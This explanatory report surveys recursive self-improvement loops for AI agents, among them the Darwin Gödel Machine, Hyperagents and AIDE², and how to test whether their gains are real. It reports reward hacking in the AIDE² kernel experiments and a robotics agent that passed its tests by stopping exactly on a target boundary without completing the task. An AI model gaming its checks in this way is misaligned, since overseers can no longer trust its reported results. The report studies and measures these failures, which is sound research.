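For two rounds, the internal score and the leaderboard score rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The leaderboard score hardly moved. The agents then gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. In the fourth round, the system looked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one, and it reached 0.86 on the leaderboard. The best human entry had 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000.

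Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. It worked out for itself which puzzles were misleading it and what to try instead. But people had instructed it, in rules it couldn't edit, to treat the leaderboard as the authority and to watch for a gap between the two scores, so they had decided which score to trust. The result also comes from a single run that nobody has repeated, and the final improvement was one hundredth of a point.

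The leaderboard wasn't a held-out test either, since the system used it in every round to decide what to try next. Over a longer run, the system's recipes could have begun to overfit the contest's puzzles, as they had overfit the internal ones. The system had no third score that would have revealed this.

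## Does the loop work outside coding?

A self-improvement loop can work outside coding, at least on tasks that a program can score. The best evidence comes from Hyperagents, a system that got better at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. Its improver also learned something that helped with a new task. But its starting agents were so poor that part of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format. An older system that people had adapted by hand also did nearly as well.

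### Why coding is a special case

An agent's harness is code, so editing it is a coding task. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on this overlap. If an agent gets better at fixing bugs in other people's software, it should also get better at changing its own code, so one score can serve as a measure of both skills.

Suppose the agent writes poems. An edit to its harness might improve them, perhaps by making the agent write several drafts and keep the best. But writing better poems doesn't make the agent any better at editing Python, so its next edit will probably be no better than its last. Choosing parents by their scores won't help either, because it favours agents that write good poems, whether or not they can program.

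Even in coding, the overlap seems to be only partial. Better coding agents showed no sign of making more useful edits, but self-editing also kept more agents working, and Rong He found that this benefit grew as the search went on. The share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench to 55% in the second half. When the original agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%.

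The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on coding because the prompt it uses to diagnose failures asks for a plan to improve the agent's "coding ability". People wrote that prompt, and the agents can't change it. Someone who wanted the system to write poems would have to rewrite the prompt first.

### Putting the improver inside the program

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which edits the program. Since the improver is part of the program, it can also edit itself. In a hyperagent for poetry, the improver might start recording which edits had led to better poems, and could then draw on that record for every later edit.

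The starting program is very simple. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its improver has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

The search works much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's improver uses the results of earlier versions to write a new version of the whole program. If the system later picks that version as a parent, its modified improver writes the next one.

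The improver can change the program's prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and how often the program calls the language model. It cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

The improver in Hyperagents therefore still has to be able to program, although the task no longer has to require programming. Outside the coding experiment, the programming skill came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed.

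### How well it did

Zhang and colleagues first checked that the new design still worked for coding. Over 80 rounds on Polyglot, the median score of five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the fifty exercises that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, though it started from a higher score on the full benchmark. Giving up the coding-specific prompt thus reduced coding performance only slightly, but making the improver editable brought no clear advantage.

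The main experiment combined two other tasks in the same runs. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns by trial and error. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forwards. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

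Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original improver makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
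| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Fixed solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review came from learning to give a readable answer. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the evaluator couldn't read them. An agent that accepts every paper would do far better, since a version that accepted 99% of the practice papers during one search was right 49% of the time. The best agents were roughly 20 percentage points more accurate than that version.

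The same problem affects the ablations. When the original improver made every edit, the median score in paper review was 0.0, so at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got nothing right. Those agents had probably never learned the format. The search rules made this more likely. A new version got a full evaluation only if it judged at least one of ten papers correctly and wrote at least one working reward function, so an edit that solved only one of these problems earned little credit.

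The robot scores are more informative, since even the starting agent sometimes wrote a reward that worked. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 with the original improver and to 0.372 with an editable one. This is good evidence that letting the improver change helped. But the original improver had only its one-line instruction, so the result doesn't show that an editable improver beats a carefully designed fixed one.

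The hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test of that. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its prompt to suit the two new tasks, and its scores rose from zero to 0.590 and 0.348. Hyperagents had a higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five runs. With so few runs, an exact version of that test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if one system wins all five pairings, so it could easily miss a modest real advantage.

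The robots' behaviour does suggest a difference between the two systems. The customised system often wrote rewards that made the robot stand as tall as it could, and its median score equals that of a simple reward for height, which always has that effect. Hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. Even if its true advantage is small, Hyperagents worked without anyone rewriting a prompt for each new task, which matters for a loop meant to work on any task.

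### What "paper review" measured

The reviewing agent produced a single word, "accept" or "reject". Zhang and colleagues scored it by how often it agreed with the decisions of two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, between 2023 and 2025. They didn't assess whether the agent could find a flaw in a proof or give a researcher useful advice, and they say that the test doesn't measure the quality of reviews.

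An agent's decisions can match past ones for reasons unrelated to a paper's merits. The agent may learn what share of papers the conferences accept, or the language model may have memorized the published outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for either. The best agent's instructions included a long list of criteria such as novelty and soundness, but also a rule to reject when in doubt. Much of the search consisted of adjusting how readily the agent rejected papers. One version judged 63% of the practice papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. A later attempt to make the reviewer fairer led it to accept 94% of papers and cut its accuracy to 52%.

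The peer-review task was as easy for the loop to score as a multiple-choice exam because every paper came with a recorded answer, even though peer review is subjective and the task was meant to represent work that is hard to verify. The Hyperagents reviewer had a harder job in the Red Queen experiments, where it judged AI-written papers, than the one this score measures.

### Taking the improver to a new task

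If the improver had become better at improving, it should also help on a task it had never worked on. To test this, Zhang and colleagues held out one task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent gave each solution one of four grades, and its score was the share of grades that matched those of human experts.

They measured the improver with a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver, which stays fixed, gets a starting task agent *A* and produces *k* new ones by editing *A* and its descendants. If *S* is the score on the test tasks, then

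$$\mathrm{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\ldots,A_k\}} S(A') \;-\; S(A)$$

If the starting agent scores 0.10 and the best of fifty new agents scores 0.40, imp@50 is 0.30. Zhang and colleagues picked the best agent by its score on separate validation tasks, so that a lucky test score couldn't affect the choice.

From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later. They then ran each hyperagent's improver for 50 rounds on the grading task. The median imp@50 was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original improver. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine also scored 0.0, so their earlier learning did not carry over to grading.

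In the first version of this experiment, the whole hyperagent moved to the new task, so the benefit might have come from its task agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng pointed out the problem in October 2026 and did not count the experiment as a swap test, a comparison of two improvers from the same start. In a revision the following month, Zhang and colleagues moved the two parts separately:

| What moved to the new task | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
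|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The improver clearly carried nearly all of the benefit. It worked in every run, while the task agent alone helped much in only one.

It is less clear what the improver had learned. Zhang and colleagues credit features the improvers had added to themselves, such as a record of each version's scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. One stored note compared a harsh reviewer with a more balanced one and proposed combining their strengths. This explanation comes from reading the programs. An experiment without the memory or the score record would test it directly.

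A simpler explanation is that the improvers may mainly have learned to get a broken agent working. They had already dealt with unreadable answers in paper review and with reward functions that wouldn't run. On the grading task, the starting agent scored zero because it again used the wrong format, while picking one of the four grades at random would have scored about 0.25. Fixing broken agents is a useful general skill, but it wouldn't keep producing gains once the agent worked.

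Two further experiments suggest that the later gains are smaller. In one, the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds. Those that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have helped the transferred hyperagents at the start but to have had little effect on their final scores.

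In the other, a transferred improver began with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that already worked. Over 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, but somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. This gain is far smaller than 0.63. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the original improver would have done from the same starting point.

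### What Hyperagents has not shown

Zhang and colleagues say that their system falls short of "truly unbounded progress" mainly because its tasks are fixed, as is the outer process that evaluates agents and chooses which ones to build on. They report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and scores never changed. Their robotics results come from one robot and two tasks. They gave each system the same number of rounds rather than the same amount of computation, so an improver that had learned to make more model calls could use more computation in each round.

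In a separate experiment, the system could also rewrite one part of the outer process, the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In all five runs, it wrote a version of a well-known method that gives extra weight to options tried less often. The median score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's rule and 0.532 with the rule people had designed. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results show no sign that the system could write a better search rule than its designers.

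Zhang and colleagues present Hyperagents as a framework for "any computable task". The design may well be that general, but the experiments cover only tasks with a ready-made score. For a task without one, such as writing poetry, a hyperagent would still need a person or another system to judge its output. Most research has the same limit. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 65 worked in areas where answers are easy to verify. The other 25 included open-ended work graded by people or models, and five of those reported no evaluation beyond the tasks used for development.

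### Robots

Robots are a harder test because their trials take real time and someone has to put the objects back. Agents that control robots can still learn from their own attempts. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes PEAR, a method that trained a 27-billion-parameter model using only success or failure in simulated tasks as feedback. The model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. It also succeeded in 60% of trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never trained with, while the untrained model failed every time. But the training procedure was fixed, so the model got better at moving objects, not at improving itself.

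Recursive updates are much rarer. The survey compares 29 systems that revise their memory, tools or control code, and counts only seven in which a change affected the improvement process. One of them, EmbodiedRSI, keeps hypotheses about its failures and uses them to choose its next physical experiments. Another, MEMENTO, revises the evaluator that scores its candidate programs. An eighth case, Auto-Robotist, designs robot bodies and keeps a library of design rules that guides its later proposals.

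The survey found no system whose changed improvement process was compared with a frozen copy given the same starting point and budget. It also found no robot system that revised its training procedure and then reused the new version on later tasks, although it describes this as the most direct way for a robot's improvement to become recursive.

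## Does the agent get better at improving itself?

A few experiments suggest that an agent can get better at improving itself, but they cover narrow settings, and nobody has shown the effect growing over time. The evidence that loops produce better agents is much stronger. People often confuse the two because a rising score is consistent with both.

### Five claims about a loop

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's score rises from 40% to 60% over fifty rounds. Its makers could mean at least five things when they say that the loop works. Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate these claims and list the evidence each one needs:

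| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | The original and final agents, on equal budgets, attempt tasks that played no part in choosing between versions, and the grader doesn't share the bias of the loop's own judge | A higher score on the tasks the loop used |
| Gains add up over rounds | Scores on such tasks at several points during the run | One test at the end |
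| Gains recur | Two or more complete runs from the same start, with a test of each result | Several tests of one finished agent |
| The improver is better | An earlier and a later improver work on the same starting agent with the same budget, and a test compares the agents they produce | A better final agent, or an improver that can edit itself |
| Improver gains grow | The same comparison repeated over time, with a growing advantage and a count of the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

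A loop can satisfy one claim without satisfying the ones above it. An improver might get better while the agent's gains shrink, because only the hardest bugs are left. A loop might reach 60% in every run but make all its progress in one jump, so its gains don't build on each other. A loop whose improver never changes isn't recursive, but it can still produce better agents steadily and reliably, which would be useful.

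Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found cases where the weaker evidence was misleading. In one robotics project, the agent's new skills passed their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for. The test of whether it had reached a target used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface. A system that reads electrocardiograms cut its error rate on its feedback data from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, but its successive gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. In MedForge-RSI, a medical project, the best result from a single run often did not recur in other runs.

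### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these claims on one system, AIDE², which they built at the company Weco AI. AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program, such as one that trains a model, and a way to score it, such as the model's accuracy. The agent edits the program, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget on model calls and computing. It then chooses one version to submit. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system grades the rewritten agent by running it on a fixed set of tasks. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, puzzles that call for clever algorithms, and harness design.

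While working on a task, the research agent sees only a public score. The system then scores the submitted program on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its grade is higher, so an agent gains nothing by overfitting the public score. Private scoring affected which agents were accepted, since about a quarter of the graded agents that were rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score.

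The fixed budget stops an agent from getting a better grade just by spending more. But the outer agent can read the grades of all earlier versions, so a long run could still overfit the private data. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also needed benchmarks that the loop had never used.

The inner loop started with a pared-down research agent. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years, and it stayed the same throughout the main run. In eight days it made 99 proposals. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs also raised the grade, with two and four accepted changes.

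Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five styles of solution, and every five steps it tries to improve the best one in a different style. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the held-out benchmarks. Some of the new code did nothing useful. For example, a rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores never changed the agent's choice in any held-out run.

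The final agent also contains a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. That is reassuring, but it also means the agent's code could affect how the agent was scored.

### Did AIDE² produce a better agent?

Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench has programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench has machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench has research projects in machine learning. The fourth test, based on WeatherBench 2, asks the agent to improve a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the tasks that guided the search. The table gives average scores with their standard errors:

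| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

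This is strong evidence that the final agent is better than the starting one. The final agent also clearly beats the production agent on ALE-Bench, but their scores on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are too close to tell which is better. The weather result comes from only three attempts at one task, but both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in every attempt, while the other two agents each found a comparable one at most once.

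There is less evidence that gains continued to accumulate. The grade that guided the search kept rising between steps 47 and 85, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear further gain. The held-out results also come from the main run alone, so they don't show whether the gains would recur in other runs.

The final harness also helped other models, though not always. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting one. The starting harness did worse partly because its prompts kept growing, and 48 attempts ended early when the prompts exceeded the model's limit. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

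Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task the loop had never practised. The agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The researchers timed each kernel alone, which gave the score the agent saw, and then inside a program that trains a model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster alone but crashed during training or kept less than half its speedup there. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The production agent's rate was 39%.

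The loop hadn't selected for this directly. One possible cause is that the final agent adds a reminder to its prompts that the model will be scored on private data, but Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which changes were responsible. Their definition also counts kernels that failed in training by accident, and the final agent's lead over the production agent is about three cases out of 38.

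### How many useless changes would a loop accept?

A loop with noisy scores will accept some changes even if none of them helps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how many. Suppose every proposal is exactly as good as the original agent, each score contains an independent random error from the same distribution, and the loop accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far. The order of the scores is then pure chance, so the *i*-th score has a probability of 1/*i* of being the highest yet. The original agent's score comes first, so the average number of accepted changes among *N* proposals is

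$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}$$

For 99 proposals, this is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. For 1,000 proposals it is only 6.5, because a record gets harder to beat as it rises. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero, even though the best score will look like a real gain, as with the eighty equal versions described earlier.

Real systems show the same effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a system named Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

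AIDE² accepted seven, two and four changes in its three runs. The average of 4.3 is close to the 4.2 estimated for luck alone, but this is weak evidence that luck explains the results. Luck would get fewer changes accepted than that estimate, because many proposals were much worse than the current agent or didn't run, and agents that attempt the same tasks share some of their errors. A loop might also make real progress in two or three large steps. The held-out benchmarks are much better evidence, because an agent that got a lucky grade would have no advantage on them.

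### Keeping false improvements out

Held-out tasks lose their value if a loop keeps reusing them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that a loop can accept a useless change. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates, or run so many tests that a useless change is bound to pass one by chance. Both can happen even with fresh tasks in every round, and standard statistical corrections deal with them. The third problem comes from reusing the same tasks, because the results influence the next proposals and the candidates gradually adapt to those tasks. The usual corrections don't solve this, because they assume that the candidates were designed without using the test tasks.

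Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, gives the improver no scores. The improver learns only which candidate passed, if any, much as in SEAL. But even these decisions reveal something about the tasks, so REUSE allows for every sequence of decisions that could have happened. If each round has *K* candidates, and the loop has accepted *p* changes before round *t*, it could have done so in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine, it divides a total allowance for error *α* among its tests, and each comparison gets a share of

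$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

With a 5% allowance, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the whole run is a real improvement. The guarantee requires the test tasks to be a random sample of the work that matters.

The standard becomes very strict. Suppose the bug-fixing loop tests one candidate per round. In the first round, *δ* is 1.25%, and a candidate would pass if it fixed about eight bugs that the old agent had missed and broke nothing. In round 100, after seven acceptances, *δ* is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and a candidate would have to fix about sixty such bugs, again without breaking anything. A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine fixed seven tasks and broke six, so it would fail even in the first round.

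Sun and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing REUSE on a task with thousands of examples, predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning program, for 200 rounds. They ran each rule 30 times and checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never saw. With 2,000 examples in the reused test set, the results included:

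| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best candidate if it beats the current program | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Search from a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Divide the allowance equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under the other rules were false improvements, while REUSE accepted none. But the simplest rule produced an equally good final program, so its false improvements did little lasting harm here. The main benefit of REUSE was that each change it accepted could be trusted to be a real improvement.

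The equal division also let no false improvements through, although it doesn't correct for reused tasks. REUSE probably made more progress because it gives the first round's tests up to fifty times as large a share of the allowance, when big improvements are still available. With 10,000 examples, the final gains were closer, at 7.19 and 6.90 points. Sun and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on coding agents, whose benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks.

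### Why one run can't show a better improver

Even if every gain in a run is real, the gains don't show whether the improver got better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. For instance, B might know the right answers but write them in the wrong format, as the starting agents in Hyperagents did, while A still has nearly everything to learn.

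Suppose a loop has A early in its run and B later. Its history then fills in only two cells of this table:

| | Gain from agent A | Gain from agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | Not observed |
| Later improver | Not observed | 0.8 |

The two improvers are equally good, and the later one only looks eight times as good because B was easier to improve. Matching the agents' scores doesn't prevent this mistake, because both scored zero. If an agent is already close to the highest possible score, a much better improver may produce a smaller gain than its predecessor did and so look worse.

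Repeating the run doesn't solve the problem. In many loops, the agent's state determines which improver works on it, so nobody sees another improver work on the same agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that any amount of data from such runs is consistent with the improver making no difference.

A swap test fills in the missing cells. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers exact copies of one agent and the same budget, then test the agents they produce. In the example, both improvers would add 0.8 to B. The result could differ for another starting agent, so a general claim needs an average over several starting agents.

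In one ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent made every edit. Comparing that run with the normal one helps to show whether letting the improver change is useful over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because the two runs soon contain different agents and the improvers then face different problems.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test. They call it the ignition test because they think self-improvement can accelerate only if an agent discovers agents that run the loop better than it does.

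All six runs began with the agent from step 47 in the inner loop. In three runs, a copy of that agent also handled the outer loop. In the other three, Weco's production agent handled the outer loop, as it had in the main run. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent in the outer loop and 0.782 with the production agent. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but individual runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

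The production agent was a strong baseline, and the discovered agent did not do obviously worse. But the test gives little evidence of how much the loop had improved its own agent's ability to make improvements. Measuring that would require comparing the discovered agent with the pared-down agent the loop started from, which might have done much worse in the outer loop or about as well.

A firmer answer would take much more computation. Halving the uncertainty in an average takes four times as many runs, and every run requires grading dozens of new agents on the full set of tasks. Srikanth and colleagues would also want to test the winners on held-out benchmarks. A lucky grade can stall a run, because every later proposal has to beat it.

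### Swap tests that favoured the later improver

Tan and colleagues got a clearer result with their system MetaRSI, which improves a 35-billion-parameter model by creating training data, editing its harness and adjusting its weights. A scheduler decides which of these to do next. After each complete cycle, called a term, the system revises the scheduler's instructions based on what worked.

After the first term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget and hidden test tasks. Averaged over four benchmarks and five runs, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one 7.2. The revised improver also did better on each benchmark. This is good evidence of a better improver, at least for this system and these tasks. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the resources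 used to revise the improver are counted separately from the matched budgets.

Tan and colleagues then continued both versions to a fifth term. The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without, and the gap widened every term. But the gain per term shrank in both versions, from 7.2 to 1.4 points with revisions and from 4.9 to 0.7 without. On average, each gain was about 0.58 times the previous one with revisions and 0.52 times without. If those ratios continued, both totals would level off.

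This doesn't show whether the improver's advantage was growing. The two copies became different systems after the second term, so the later terms aren't swap tests. The benchmarks also have maximum scores, which would make gains shrink even if the improver kept getting better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the results from MetaRSI and AIDE² apply to their particular settings and don't prove that recursion can accelerate indefinitely. Another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Hao Wu and colleagues (2026), likewise finds that systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but doesn't find that their improvement reliably accelerates.

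Other swap tests suggest the result depends on the model. STOP's self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4, but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with one model in every role, the later model was usually the better planner. The November revision of Hyperagents moved the improver to a new task without its task agent. The later improver also did better there, though it may mainly have learned to repair broken agents.

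### How often researchers run these tests

To find out how common such evidence is, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint server for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. There were 173 by 17 October 2026, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They found 114 studies that ran an improvement loop and reported the result, 90 of which described their loop as recursive self-improvement.

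| Claim | Test that Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains add up | Such an evaluation, or a partly separate one, at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that made the claim (60%) |
| Gains recur | Evaluation of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver is better | Swap test with matched budgets | 4 of the 26 that made the claim (15%) |

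Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 19% of 90 studies included a control with useless proposals or scrambled feedback to estimate how much of the gain came from luck. They didn't measure how often studies test whether an improver's gains grow.

Cost probably explains why so few studies repeat the whole loop, since each run may involve training models or testing hundreds of agents. It explains the shortage of swap tests less convincingly, because 23 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver did run some kind of comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the study's method. But most of them compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, or with a different method. More experiments like these wouldn't settle whether the later improver is better than the earlier one.

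The percentages are approximate. An AI assistant first classified the papers, and a human coder independently classified a random sample of 30. A third reader settled their 177 disagreements without knowing who had made which classification, and sided with the human in 174. In the corrected sample, only 45% of the studies that called their loops recursive evaluated them on tasks not used for selection, and only 14% evaluated repeated runs. The full count therefore probably makes the field look more careful than it is. The figure for swap tests is more reliable because a separate human coder checked every study that claimed a better improver.

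The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase and unpublished company research. To see whether other research looked different, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known studies of self-improvement, 18 of them from outside their search. Five had evaluated repeated runs. Of the eight that claimed a better improver, only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point. Hyperagents was among the other seven because its revision had not yet appeared.

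## Why is the full loop a long-term target?

In every loop described so far, people supplied most of the parts. The last row of this table shows what the full goal would require instead.

| System | Tasks | Measure | Rule for keeping changes | Budget | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Public bug reports and exercises | The tests that come with them | Keep any agent that can still edit code | 80 rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the bug reports |
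| Hyperagents | Paper review and robot rewards | Past conference decisions and a simulator's scores | Much the same as above | 100 rounds | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| AIDE² | Engineering problems and puzzles | Average score on private data | Keep only an agent with a higher grade | A fixed amount per task, for eight days | Existing models |
| A-Evolve-Training | A contest's logic puzzles | The contest's leaderboard | Trust the leaderboard over internal scores | Four rounds of eight agents | A 30-billion-parameter model |
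| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Code, papers and proofs | Tests, plus judges that the search evolves | A new judge must match human decisions better | A limit on evaluations | GPT-6 Astra for code |
| Absolute Zero | The model writes them, in three formats people chose | Whether running the code gives the right result | A fixed training procedure | A fixed amount of training | A seven-billion-parameter model |
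| Lee and colleagues' loop | Research projects that GPT-5.5 wrote | The model's own judgement | Train on the best 15 of 18 attempts | Two cycles | Qwen3.6-27B |
| **The full goal** | Any task, including new ones | The system chooses and revises it | The system chooses and revises it | People may still set a limit | The system can retrain or replace it |

The first few methods are usable now. A company with a few hundred past tasks and a reliable way to score them could run a loop like AIDE² and reasonably hope to get a better agent. Absolute Zero and the loop by Lee and colleagues went further by letting models write the tasks or judge the results, but people still set the rest of the loop.

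Handing one column over to the system also makes the others harder to check. People can use a fixed measure to tell whether a system that picks its own tasks is improving, but not if the system also picks the measure.

### What it costs to find the next improvement

Even with a fixed measure, each gain is expensive to confirm. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the average edit raised the score by 1.1 points, while a typical edit changed the result on about 13 of 58 tasks. To measure a gain that small with a standard error half its size, the old and new agents would each have to attempt about 7,400 tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. At the system's price of $350 for 60 tasks, running just the new agent on 7,400 tasks would cost about $43,000, twice as much as the whole 80-round search.

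The search can work without such tests because good edits only have to survive more often than bad ones. But a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks to measure, so gains become harder to measure as the easy improvements run out.

Better agents also have to be tested on longer tasks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could establish only that the later Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

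Research tends to get harder as a field advances. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the usual rate of progress in chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. A self-improving system could add researchers much faster by running more copies of itself, but that might not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

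### How much could progress speed up?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on writing code and running experiments and 10 on deciding what to try. If AI makes the 90 days' work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days, so it goes at most ten times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

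This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If the 90 days of work were done ten times faster instead of instantly, the whole project would go only 5.3 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

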